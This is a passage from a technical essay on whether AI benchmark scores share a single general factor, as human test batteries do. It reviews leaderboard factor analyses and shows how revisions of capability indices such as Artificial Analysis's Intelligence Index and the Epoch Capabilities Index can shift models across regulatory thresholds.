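The exception was the Cattell Culture Fair Test, whose general factor correlated with the others at 0.85 on average and 0.77 at the lowest. It has only four tests, all similar puzzles about patterns of shapes. Major reports that Johnson and colleagues attributed the lower correlations to the narrow content as well as the small number of tests. Narrowness seems the more likely cause. Having few tests makes the estimate of a factor less precise but doesn't necessarily lower its correlations. But if all four tests also draw on a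 specific skill at pattern puzzles, the general factor will include that skill, because the model can't separate it from general ability.

This is good evidence for the indifference of the indicator, at least for broad batteries. It is weaker evidence for Johnson and colleagues' suggestion that a single ability causes the correlations. Thomson's rival theory predicts much the same result, because two broad batteries would sample nearly the same mental elements.

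### Agreement between factors and agreement between scores

A person can score differently on two batteries even when their general factors correlate at 1.00. The model estimates that correlation after setting aside whatever is specific to each test, but a person's actual score includes those specific parts. In the example with tests that all correlate at 0.4, a single factor accounts for all the correlations, so the general factors of any two batteries correlate perfectly. The scores from two batteries of eight tests still correlate at only 0.84.

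An admissions office or a regulator has only the scores. Suppose 1,000 people take two batteries, their scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.95, and a university admits the top 100. About 78 people would get in on either battery, 22 only on the first, and another 22 only on the second. If the university admitted the top half instead, about 100 people would pass on one battery and fail on the other. Even with a correlation of 0.99, about 10 of the top 100 places would go to different people depending on the battery.

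Among the 100 people who did best on the first battery, the two scores would also correlate less strongly, at about 0.78 rather than 0.95. These people differ less in ability, so the parts of their scores specific to each battery matter relatively more.

Floyd and colleagues' data suggest how large the problem is for small batteries. They estimated how closely the first component of each battery matched the true general factor. If two batteries have nothing in common except that factor, squaring the estimate gives the expected correlation between their scores. The last column assumes a bell curve again:

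| Tests in each battery | Estimated match with the general factor | Expected correlation between two batteries' scores | Of the top 100 in 1,000, how many drop out on the other battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 37 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 45 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 56 |

Major, whose thesis Wendy Johnson supervised, repeated Floyd and colleagues' analysis with the tests from the twin study and reached a less favorable conclusion. He compared scores from small batteries with estimates of the true general factor and judged that the small batteries were not accurate enough for theoretical research, particularly with PCA. His loadings had at first looked more dependable than Floyd and colleagues', largely because he had tracked a more diverse set of tests. The dependability coefficient rises when the tests differ more from each other, even if the batteries are no better.

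This is consistent with *Just one g*, because broad batteries can share a general factor even though any one battery measures it with error. According to *How Can General Intelligence Composites Most Accurately Index Psychometric g*, the accuracy of a composite score is affected by the number of tests in it, the size of their loadings and their variety.

### The conditions behind the human result

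AI benchmarks have one clear advantage over human mental tests, which is that they correlate more strongly with each other. If mental tests correlate at 0.4, each battery needs about 29 of them for two batteries' total scores to correlate at 0.95. At 0.79, the average correlation between benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?*, five per battery would be enough, provided that benchmarks in different batteries correlate as strongly as those in the same battery. That depends on what causes the correlation, and the human studies had relevant conditions that AI evaluators can't easily reproduce.

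Most test-takers in the human studies were unrelated, and researchers who study twins know who is related to whom. Outsiders often can't tell how much any two language models have in common. A hundred models from a handful of developers may therefore provide much less information about how abilities correlate than a hundred people would.

Johnson and colleagues also removed the effects of age and sex from all their scores before analyzing them. For models, the nearest equivalent of age is the release date. But a correction for release date, like Krakauer's, can't remove the effects of training practices that models of the same period share, such as a new method that improves mathematics and programming together.

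The people in these studies had no particular reason to prepare for the tests, but various forms of training can increase IQ scores (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007). Suppose someone practises for a battery of eight tests that correlate at 0.4 and gains half a standard deviation on each. Their total score rises by 0.73 standard deviations, enough to move from the 71st percentile to the 90th. If the practice doesn't carry over to other tests, their score on a second battery doesn't change. The ranking would stay the same if everyone practised equally, but AI developers have different priorities and don't all train for the same benchmarks to the same extent.

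Krakauer points out that people design benchmarks with the abilities of current models in mind, which creates a feedback loop that psychological testing lacks. A benchmark that every leading model can already do is of little use, so designers look for tasks on which models still fail or differ. New benchmarks are therefore not a random sample of possible tasks, and they may not correlate with the old ones as the old ones correlated with each other.

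Finally, human tests stay in use much longer than AI benchmarks. The twin study ran from 1979 to 2000 and used a 1955 version of the Wechsler scale throughout. Of the 436 participants, 307 had complete results on all three batteries after Johnson and colleagues filled in 69 of a possible 18,312 scores. According to Krakauer, AI benchmarks become saturated and are replaced within months. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. Few models have taken both the old benchmarks and their replacements, so researchers can't repeat Johnson and colleagues' study in its original form for the most common change of battery in AI, the replacement of saturated benchmarks.

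## What factor analyses of AI leaderboards have found

Researchers can rarely choose which AI models are run on which tests, so they usually run a factor analysis on an existing leaderboard, a public table of models' benchmark scores. Some have concluded that language models differ along one main dimension, while others have found three or eight. These findings disagree less than they appear to, because most of the data contain a strong first dimension, and the number of dimensions found depends heavily on the tests, the models and the statistical method.

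### Three factors among early models

Burnell and colleagues did one of the earliest of these analyses, on models from the period of GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT. They found three factors using the Hull method, which identifies the point beyond which extra factors add little to the fit. The comprehension factor covered tasks such as answering questions about a passage and summarising news articles, and the reasoning factor covered school mathematics and abstract patterns. The language modelling factor covered predicting the next piece of a text, the task on which developers originally train such models. The largest factor accounted for 33% of total variance, and all three together for 82%.

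The comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22. These data also had a fairly strong general dimension. The 27 tasks had a mean correlation of 0.56, so the formula given earlier implies that a single component would have accounted for at least 57% of total variance.

Language modelling probably stood apart because only some models on the leaderboard had undergone instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50).

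Twenty-nine models is a very small sample for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Burnell and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and got much the same three groups of tasks. But the reasoning factor mostly separates two closely related OpenAI models from the rest. Those two scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, the next best scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 scored between 0 and −0.6. Any tasks on which those two happened to excel would correlate strongly, whatever the tasks had in common.

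### Why 85% became 66%

Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for published models. One factor accounted for 85% of total variance, and he got the same figure from 88 models on an older set of ten language tests. In the version he published with Gilles Gignac in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024, the general factor accounted for only 66%.

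The sample changed from every model on the leaderboard to 591 reasonably distinct ones. That probably had little effect, since larger and smaller samples gave similar results in the journal version. The set of tests changed much more. The first version used 22 tests, 19 of them subject exams from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions at school, university and professional level. Ilić had dropped every test on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, roughly the score expected from guessing, which removed most of the mathematics. The journal version used 12 tests, five of them mathematical.

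From the correlations that Ilić and Gignac published, one can work out how much this matters. The seven tests of language and knowledge correlate with each other at 0.91 on average. The five mathematics tests correlate at only about 0.64, both with each other and with the other seven. A battery of just the seven would therefore have a first component with at least 92% of total variance, while for the five mathematics tests the minimum is 71%. The models are the same 591 in both cases. (Some of the difference is noise, because several of the mathematics tests are short. One has only 29 questions.)

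The statistical model also changed, from a single-factor model for the 85% figure to a bifactor model for the 66% figure. In a bifactor model, every test depends on a general factor and some tests also depend on a narrower one, here reading and knowledge. The narrower factor accounts for variance that a single factor would otherwise have absorbed. An ordinary PCA of the published correlations gives 76%, so roughly half of the drop from 85% to 66% reflects different data and the other half a different model.

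The first version of Ilić's paper also included a check similar to the human studies with several batteries. He drew 20 tests at random, split them into two batteries of ten, and correlated the models' factor scores on the two. The correlation averaged 0.99 over 100 repetitions, which is comparable to the result from the twin study. However, nearly all the tests were MMLU exams with the same format, so he was in effect comparing two halves of one large exam, and the result is only weak evidence about batteries from different sources.

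### Intelligence or achievement

The general factor that Ilić and Gignac found might reflect how much each model has learned and how well, which they call "artificial general achievement", and they didn't conclude that it was intelligence. An intelligence test is supposed to contain unfamiliar problems, since otherwise it measures what someone has already learned. Language models learn from text that may include the test questions or similar ones. One would expect a positive manifold whether the factor was intelligence or achievement, because good students also tend to do well in all their subjects.

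In 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued a challenge in which computers would take a new battery of tests written by experts on human intelligence. In the easier version, programmers could supply data and algorithms after seeing the tests. In the harder version, the computer could use only the data and algorithms it already had, and only success at this version would count as intelligence.

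Language models arguably meet part of the harder version, because their developers know they shouldn't train on the benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac mention this, but also point out that models often fail to generalise and make mistakes that people easily avoid. Their data can't settle the matter. The answer matters a great deal for predicting performance on tasks unlike anything in the training data, though it may matter little to someone choosing a model for familiar work.

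### What later studies repeated

Both studies used models that are now old. The newest models in Burnell and colleagues' sample date from early 2023, and the newest in Ilić and Gignac's date from the first half of 2024. Later researchers have repeatedly found a dominant first dimension, but not the same three factors that Burnell and colleagues found.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* comes closest to repeating Burnell and colleagues' work, which inspired its factor analysis. Parallel analysis kept one factor, on which every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares finished AI products, so they included no tests of raw text prediction that could have formed a language modelling factor. *One Capability or Many?* also kept one factor.

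The pattern also appears in Danish. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested 83 models on eight Danish tasks, including questions from the Danish citizenship test, news summaries and the classification of angry tweets. The first principal component accounted for 75% of total variance. The 95% in their abstract matches the first factor's share of the sum of two eigenvalues from their factor analysis, 5.9 and 0.3, rather than its share of total variance. Dividing 5.9 by 8, the total variance of eight standardised tasks, gives 74%.

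Holm and colleagues also reanalysed other leaderboards as they stood in January 2025. The Open LLM Leaderboard then had 2,859 models and six benchmarks. Kaiser's rule gave one factor and parallel analysis gave two, as in Ilić's first version. For HELM Lite, a smaller collection related to the one Burnell and colleagues had used, both rules gave two.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the outlier among these analyses. It covers 60 models on 44 tasks and keeps eight factors, which it calls skills. These include general language understanding, long documents, specialist knowledge, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Two language models generated the names from summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. Some of the factors are weakly defined. The highest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor is only 0.38.

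| Study | Models and tests | Method | Rule for the number of factors | Factors kept | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Common factors, allowed to correlate | Hull method | 3 | 82% for all three |
| Ilić, first version | 1,232 models, 22 tests | Common factors | Several rules plus judgement | 1 | 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Bifactor model | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1 general, 1 narrower | 66% for the general factor |
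| Holm and colleagues | 83 models, 8 tasks | PCA and common factors | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | 1 | 75% (PCA) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Common factors, assumed uncorrelated | Kaiser's rule plus 85% of variance | 8 | At least 85% for all eight |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Common factors | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
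| *One Capability or Many?* | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | PCA | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | 1 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | Models with 8 or more scores | PCA, with gaps filled | Parallel analysis | 1, and a borderline second | About 50% for the first |

### Why the counts run from one to eight

The number of factors found in the same data can depend on the rule for keeping them. In the journal version of their paper, Ilić and Gignac used parallel analysis, which kept one dimension. Their published correlations imply eigenvalues of about 9.14 and 1.03 for the first two components and less than 1 for the rest, so Kaiser's rule, which keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, would have narrowly kept two. The second component contrasts the mathematics tests with two tests of everyday common sense, HellaSwag and Winogrande.

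If they had chosen the number of factors by how well the model fitted, two wouldn't have been enough either. They wanted a Tucker–Lewis index of at least 0.95, but one factor scored 0.81 and two scored 0.87. They had originally expected four narrower abilities under a general one, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. After these attempts they settled on the bifactor model, and had to add three links between pairs of similar tests to make it fit.

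Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, lets through the most chance factors when there are many tests and few models. It would keep about 18 factors from purely random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks. Maimon and colleagues' data clearly aren't random, but parallel analysis would have required their eighth factor to have an eigenvalue of nearly 2 instead of 1, and some of the eight might well have fallen short of its thresholds.

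When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models, or one task at a time, their eight factors barely changed. When they asked for six or seven factors instead, some of the skills merged or disappeared. These robustness checks show that the eight-factor description is stable once one has decided on eight, but they don't settle the number of factors. Maimon and colleagues say that they don't claim to have found the one correct number of skills.

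There is also more than one way to describe the same set of factors. Take the balanced battery from earlier, with three mathematics tests and three language tests. Two factors reproduce its correlations exactly, and here are two equally good versions of them:

| | Mathematics tests | Language tests | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | 0.77 | 0.77 | 60% |
| Contrast factor | 0.45 | −0.45 | 20% |
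| *or* | | | |
| Mathematics factor | 0.86 | 0.23 | 40% |
| Language factor | 0.23 | 0.86 | 40% |

Analysts call the move from one version to the other a rotation. Both versions fit equally well and account for 80% of total variance, but a reader would report a general factor from the upper half and two separate skills from the lower half. Maimon and colleagues assume that skills are uncorrelated and favour rotations that tie each task to only a few of them. Ilić avoided such rotations because they rule out a general factor in advance. The eight skills are therefore weak evidence against a general factor.

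A general score did quite well in Maimon and colleagues' own data. They compared their results with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, compared with 0.86 for the plain average of the task scores. With so few models the difference could be luck, but dividing the scores into skills and then averaging the skill scores brought no visible benefit.

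The choice of tests also affects which factors appear, as the earlier example with a single language test showed. A narrow skill can form its own factor only if several tests draw on it, which is much more likely with 44 tasks than with eight or ten.

The range of models in the sample affects the correlations between tests just as much. Ilić's first sample included models with between one million and 180 billion parameters. If general ability accounts for 84% of the variance on each of two tests, and the rest is specific to each test, the tests correlate at 0.84. In a narrower sample, where the standard deviation of general ability is half as large, the variance due to general ability falls to a quarter, from 0.84 to 0.21, while the specific variance stays at 0.16. The correlation then falls to 0.21/0.37, or 0.57, even though the tests and the abilities they measure have not changed.

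Very weak models can also inflate correlations by splitting the sample into two groups. On the US history test in Ilić and Gignac's battery, the median score was 79%, the mean was 65% and the standard deviation was 31 points, which suggests that one group of models could answer most of the questions and another did little better than guessing. Any two tests that divide the models into the same two groups will correlate strongly, even if their scores are unrelated within each group. Weak models can't be the whole explanation, though, because *One Capability or Many?* found its 79% in a recent set of leading models.

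### What is left after the first dimension

The first component in Epoch AI's analysis explains only about half of the total variance, less than in the other studies that report one dominant dimension. Epoch AI used a broader set of benchmarks, which includes tests of video understanding, computer use and a factory-building game as well as the usual mathematics and science questions. This breadth leaves more variance for a second component to explain.

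The benchmarks with high weights on the second component are mostly agentic, meaning they require the model to carry out multi-step tasks such as operating a computer. Those with negative weights test vision and very hard mathematics. The analyst first interpreted the component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision" and bad at mathematics. A colleague said it simply distinguished Claude models from others. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

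The method may have exaggerated this borderline component. The models most similar to a given model often come from the same company, so using them to fill in missing scores could make a company's models look more alike than they are. However, the Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't fill in missing scores, and its errors for Claude models also followed a pattern. There seems to be a real but modest difference between developers. The models at both ends of the component date from 2024 and 2025, and the difference may not persist if companies change their priorities.

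Some abilities may have very little to do with the first dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* also includes a picture-puzzle test like those in human IQ tests. Models' scores on it correlated at 0.09 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles. Neither correlation is reliable, because the comparison covers at most ten models and the second figure uses only six. Still, the results suggest that benchmark designers looking for abilities that existing batteries miss might try visual puzzles.

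### Differences between models and mechanisms inside them

A factor describes how models differ and doesn't show how any single model works. In the "contingent" world Epoch AI describes, a model might have no part that all its abilities use, and damaging one ability could leave the others unaffected.

A shared mechanism can also exist without producing a factor. If all models used the same mechanism to read questions, and it worked equally well in each, every answer would depend on it. But it would cause no differences between models, so factor analysis could not detect it.

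To learn about mechanisms, researchers have to change a model and see which abilities change together. Burnell and colleagues' scores allow a few rough comparisons of this kind, because the leaderboard listed some GPT-3 models alongside instruction-tuned counterparts of the same size. In the 13-billion-parameter pair, the tuned model scored more than a standard deviation lower on language modelling (−0.99 against 0.10), slightly higher on comprehension (−0.19 against −0.34) and almost the same on reasoning. Comprehension and language modelling had correlated at 0.43 across all 29 models, so a positive correlation across models doesn't guarantee that training will move two abilities in the same direction.

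## What happens when the battery changes

The leaderboard studies each analysed a fixed battery. Anyone who maintains a capability index for several years has to change the battery, because benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them. On the evidence so far, such changes leave the ranking of models largely intact but can considerably alter their scores, on which a legal threshold depends.

### New models and new benchmarks

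Krakauer took a fixed set of benchmarks, added models one by one in order of release, and recomputed the first component's weights after each addition. If you picture the weights as an arrow in a space with one axis per benchmark, the angle between the old arrow and the new one measures how much the weights changed.

With four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems), adding a new model never turned the arrow by more than 0.57°. Krakauer then repeated the exercise with a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Adding a model then turned the arrow by 1 to 3° in most cases, and by 6.4° for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from late 2024.

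Krakauer calls this the "Great Rotation" and considers it his most consequential result. He thinks the meaning of general intelligence in AI shifted when models began to use tools and long chains of reasoning. But one model is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the finished set of 19 models turns the arrow by 5.6°, more than removing any other model does. If many models had changed in the same way, removing one would matter less. A turn of 6.4° also has almost no effect on the index. Given the eigenvalues for the full set, scores for the 19 models under the old and new weights would correlate at more than 0.999.

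The change was much larger when Krakauer added a sixth benchmark, MMLU-Pro. With five benchmarks, all the weights were nearly equal, and HumanEval, a programming test, had a weight of 0.45. With six, its weight fell to 0.20, while the tests of knowledge and reasoning had weights of 0.44 to 0.47. But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, so the sample changed along with the battery, and either change could have lowered HumanEval's weight.

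Krakauer also asked whether the general factor is getting weaker. Across the 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of total variance, or 77% after he subtracted the effect of release date. *One Capability or Many?* reports that a similar correction for its 96 configurations reduced the first of three factors from 74.5% to 59.6% of common variance, although the uncertainty range for the drop includes zero.

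Next, he split the models by period and ran a separate PCA on each group, using the four-benchmark battery:

| Period | Models | First component's share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| Later models, to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The fall to 64% rests on four models and is only a conjecture. Four models with purely random scores on four benchmarks would give a first component of about 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis can't be applied to so few models and describes the result as suggestive. (His table also gives the second eigenvalue as 1.88. With four benchmarks the eigenvalues must add up to 4, so a first component of 64% leaves at most 1.44 for the second.)

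Krakauer has a better case for the earlier decline, which is the fall in the title *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. With five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% to 77%. He attributes this to growing specialisation, since general progress can't create large differences between models released within a few months of each other. But the share would also fall if the later models were closer together in general ability. Halving the spread of general ability, with everything else unchanged, would take the share from 92% to about 75%. Krakauer doesn't test this explanation, which is plausible because average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, leaving less room for models to differ.

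### Revisions of an index in everyday use

Artificial Analysis chooses the weights for its widely quoted Intelligence Index instead of using factor analysis to set them. According to Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. A model that gains 10 points on every coding test therefore gains 2.5 points on the index. Because the category weights are fixed, adding a coding test takes weight only from other coding tests. This is a clear advantage over the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a field counts for more if it has more benchmarks.

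Artificial Analysis revises its Intelligence Index often. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0, which replaced three tests that models had largely mastered and had a top score of 51. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests to harder versions, removed one and gave agentic tasks more weight. In August 2026 it changed the models that grade the answers and updated a test of banking tasks. On 4 September it dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated, added two tests of office work and gave more weight to tests with private questions. Version 4.3 followed a few days later, with a new edition of a coding test and a new test of workflow automation.

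The table shows the scores of four leading models under successive versions of the index. The early June scores come from a copy of the leaderboard, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026).

| | 7 June | v4.1 (16 June) | v4.1.1 (August) | v4.3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | | | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 61 | 53 |

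These models' scores fell only because the tests got harder. A law with a threshold of 60 would have covered Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 7 June but neither of them on 16 June.

The June revision left those two models in the same order. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra changed places between August and September, because Opus 5 lost 12 points and Astra only 8. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis ranks Astra tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1, and Opus 5 third. A two-point lead is small, and some of it may be noise, but which of the two counted as more capable still depended on the version.

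Across a wider range of models, the index agrees fairly well with other measures. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared it with six alternatives on 20 models. The lowest rank correlation was 0.75, with ratings based on people's votes in LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The highest was 0.97, with both GPQA Diamond and Artificial Analysis's own coding index. GPQA Diamond was part of the Intelligence Index at the time, so its correlation was bound to be high.

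### Re-estimating the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates the difficulty of each benchmark, so adding a hard one doesn't automatically lower every score. Ho and colleagues tested how much the method behind it depends on the choice of benchmarks. They dropped a random part of the set, refitted the statistical model and repeated this 100 times. With all the benchmarks, the capability of the best AI models rose by 0.55 units a year. The median across the 100 refits was 0.54, with a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64.

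This shows that the trend is fairly robust, but it says little about any particular model. A trend averages over many models, and some can move up while others move down. Ho and colleagues' tables do allow a small check on individual models, because they fitted the method once to data from 2023 onwards and once with about 100 older scores added:

| | Data from 2023 onwards | Older scores added |
|---|---|---|
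| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 1.62 |

The order stays the same and no value changes by more than 0.04. This is a weak test, though, because scores from before 2023 contain little information about recent models.

In a harder test, Ho and colleagues took benchmarks from 2024 or later and divided them by whether a leading developer had ever publicly reported a score on them. They then estimated every model's capability separately from each group. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on average with the benchmarks that developers report. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap as large, so this isn't strong evidence that developers are gaming the tests.

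A difference of 0.12 units is less than three months of progress, so someone studying long-run trends can ignore it. It matters more for ranking the best models, because GPT-5 was only 0.14 units ahead of o3 and the top ten were all within about 0.2 units of each other. If a change of benchmarks moved one of these models by 0.12 relative to the others, that model could pass most of them.

Routine updates of the published index have caused smaller changes. The value for o1 rose from 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's table to 142.7 in a later one, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart. A shift of 0.4 would matter only for a model very close to a threshold.

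### Same order, different distances

The clearest evidence that a ranking can hold while the numbers change comes from economics. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures how fast the price of using AI models is falling by estimating how the price of a given level of capability changed between January 2025 and July 2026. Posted prices alone don't show this, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

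This required a capability scale, which Zhu fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. The method resembles the ECI's. Ten older benchmarks serve as anchors that connect early models with recent ones. Zhu then checked whether each anchor behaved consistently over time, by comparing models from different release years with the same estimated capability. If the later models do unexpectedly well on a benchmark, they may have seen its questions in training, a problem known as contamination. Nine anchors had enough data for this check, and six of them failed it. (Models from different years also differ in other ways, so the check can't prove contamination.)

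When Zhu removed the six benchmarks and refitted the scale, the ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The price index changed much more. The size of the change depended on how Zhu dealt with the uncertainty in each model's estimated capability:

| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | Annual fall in log price, all ten anchors | Without the six | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
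| Ignore it | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Draw many plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

In ordinary terms, the top row means that prices fell by 59% a year with all ten anchors and by 32% without the six. The bottom row uses the treatment Zhu had chosen in advance, and there the difference could be zero, since its 95% interval runs from −0.32 to 0.67. Zhu can't say which treatment is right. (*One Capability or Many?*, also by Zhu, quotes a difference of 0.49 from an earlier version of the work.)

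A ranking depends only on which of two models is better, but a price index also depends on how much better it is. With all ten anchors and no allowance for uncertainty, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically had a log price 1.00 higher. Without the six benchmarks, that figure was 0.48. The average capability of the models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations either way, but without the six benchmarks that rise corresponded to only about half as large a difference in log price. In Zhu's words, "agreement on rankings does not license claims about levels or increments".

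A legal threshold is set at a level of capability, so changing the scale can change which models it covers even if their ranking stays the same. Suppose three models score 0, 1 and 2 on one scale, and 0, 0.2 and 2 on another. A threshold of 0.5 covers the middle model on the first scale but not on the second.

### Weights, scale, saturation and coverage

A new battery can change a model's index value by changing the weights, the scale, the degree of saturation or the coverage (which models have scores on which benchmarks). These changes have different effects, but several usually happen at once, as they did when Krakauer added his sixth benchmark.

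Changing the weights, while keeping them all positive, can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on at least one benchmark. If one model leads another by 8 points on agentic tasks and trails by 8 on knowledge, the two tie under equal weights. Weighting agentic tasks at 60% and knowledge at 40% puts the first model 1.6 points ahead, about the size of the gaps at the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

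A change of scale can shift every model's score even when the weights stay the same. If a leading model scores 90% on a nearly solved benchmark with a 10% weight, and a new benchmark on which it scores 30% takes that place at the same weight, the model's average falls by 6 points. The models' ranking may stay the same. This effect accounts for much of the change in the Intelligence Index in 2026, and it is the easiest of these changes to correct.

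As benchmarks saturate, an average of percentages makes two strong models look much closer together than two weaker ones that are equally far apart in capability. On the ECI's S-shaped curve with a slope of 1, the first unit of capability above a benchmark's difficulty raises the score from 50% to 73%, but the fourth raises it only from 95% to 98%.

Index builders can counter the compression of scores near 0% and 100% by stretching the scale there. Zhu's method does this by converting each percentage into a logit, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. After this conversion, the step from 98% to 99% counts for as much as the step from 50% to 67%. But on a test with 200 questions, 98% and 99% differ by two answers, so a couple of faulty questions could noticeably change a model's estimated capability. Ho and colleagues instead minimise errors in the percentages themselves, which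 gives such small differences much less influence. Two careful methods can therefore space the best models differently even with identical data.

Whether a benchmark has saturated can also depend on the definition. Zhu checked whether leading models scored within a set distance of the maximum. One benchmark counted as saturated at a distance of 2 percentage points, three at 5 points, and six at 10 points. A regulator who promised to replace saturated benchmarks would have to pick one of these definitions.

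Coverage is the least visible problem, because a published index looks the same whether it is based on five scores or thirty. New benchmarks start with hardly any results. Version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index upgraded three tests, and about three weeks later, on 6 July 2026, *One Capability or Many?* found that only 103 of 421 reasonably well-covered model configurations had scores on all three.

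Missing scores can also bias an index. Epoch AI found an uneven profile in Claude models, so a Claude model with results only from agentic benchmarks would probably get too high a value, and one with results only from vision benchmarks would probably get too low a value. Developers decide which scores to publish, so these gaps may not be accidental. In Zhu's data, developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten anchors and 19% of the scores on other benchmarks.

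In the same data, Zhu found that the most capable models were measured more precisely than the least capable, even though saturation might be expected to make them the hardest to measure. This helps regulators interested in the most advanced models. The typical standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth, mainly because leading models are tested on more benchmarks. The calculation assumes that the scores are sound and that a single scale fits every model, so these errors don't include the effects of contamination or of an uneven profile.

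### Why a stable ranking doesn't fix the threshold

The rank correlation of 0.998 covers all 496 models, most of which are nowhere near the top. Reversing the order of the 49 best models and leaving the other 447 where they were would still give a rank correlation of 0.998. Nothing suggests that this happened in Zhu's data, but a regulator cares mostly about those 49 models, and the correlation alone gives very little information about their order.

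Separately built indices agree less closely. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the ECI across 504 models, even though both draw heavily on Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores. If capabilities followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the models in the top tenth on one index would be outside the top tenth on the other.

How many models change sides also depends on where the threshold is. In MEO Advisors' list from 7 June, GPT-5.5 scored 60.2 and the next model 57.3. No model would have been within a point of a threshold of 59, but four would have been within half a point of 57: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7 Max. A minor update could easily have moved one of them across. A regulator can place a threshold in a gap at first, but new models may soon fill the gap.

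Anchoring the scale to fixed models solves part of the problem. Suppose two reference models score 50 and 60 on an old battery and 40 and 48 on its replacement. The regulator can convert the new scores so that the reference models get 50 and 60 again:

converted score = 50 + 10 × (new score − 40) / 8

Suppose a third model scored 58 on the old battery. If it scores 46.4 on the new one, its converted score is still 58, so the apparent drop comes entirely from the change of scale. If it scores 44, its converted score is 55, which puts it below a threshold of 57 that it previously met. No conversion based on the reference models can prevent this, and arguably none should, because the model did worse relative to the reference models on the new battery than on the old one.

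The ECI's two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150), keep the origin and the unit fixed in this way when Epoch AI adds benchmarks. They don't fix the spacing of the other models, and the effect on a model's score is larger the further it is from both anchors. For example, if a new battery reduced the estimated distance between the anchors by 5% but left the distance from GPT-5 to a model at 170 unchanged, the conversion would raise that model's score by about one point.

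A simpler rule is to set the threshold at a single reference model's score on the current battery. This protects against revisions that change the scale of the scores, but not against those that change the order of the models. With GPT-5.5 as the reference, Claude Opus 4.8 would have been over the threshold both before and after the June revision, even though both models' scores fell by more than five points. With Claude Opus 5 as the reference, GPT-6 Astra would have been under the threshold on version 4.1.1 and over it on version 4.3.

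A threshold set by one reference model also depends on that model's peculiarities. If a new battery includes several tests at which the reference model is unusually bad, the threshold falls and more models cross it. Averaging the scores of several reference models would reduce this error, and using four models with unrelated peculiarities would halve it. Four models from the same company would help less, since they probably share strengths and weaknesses.

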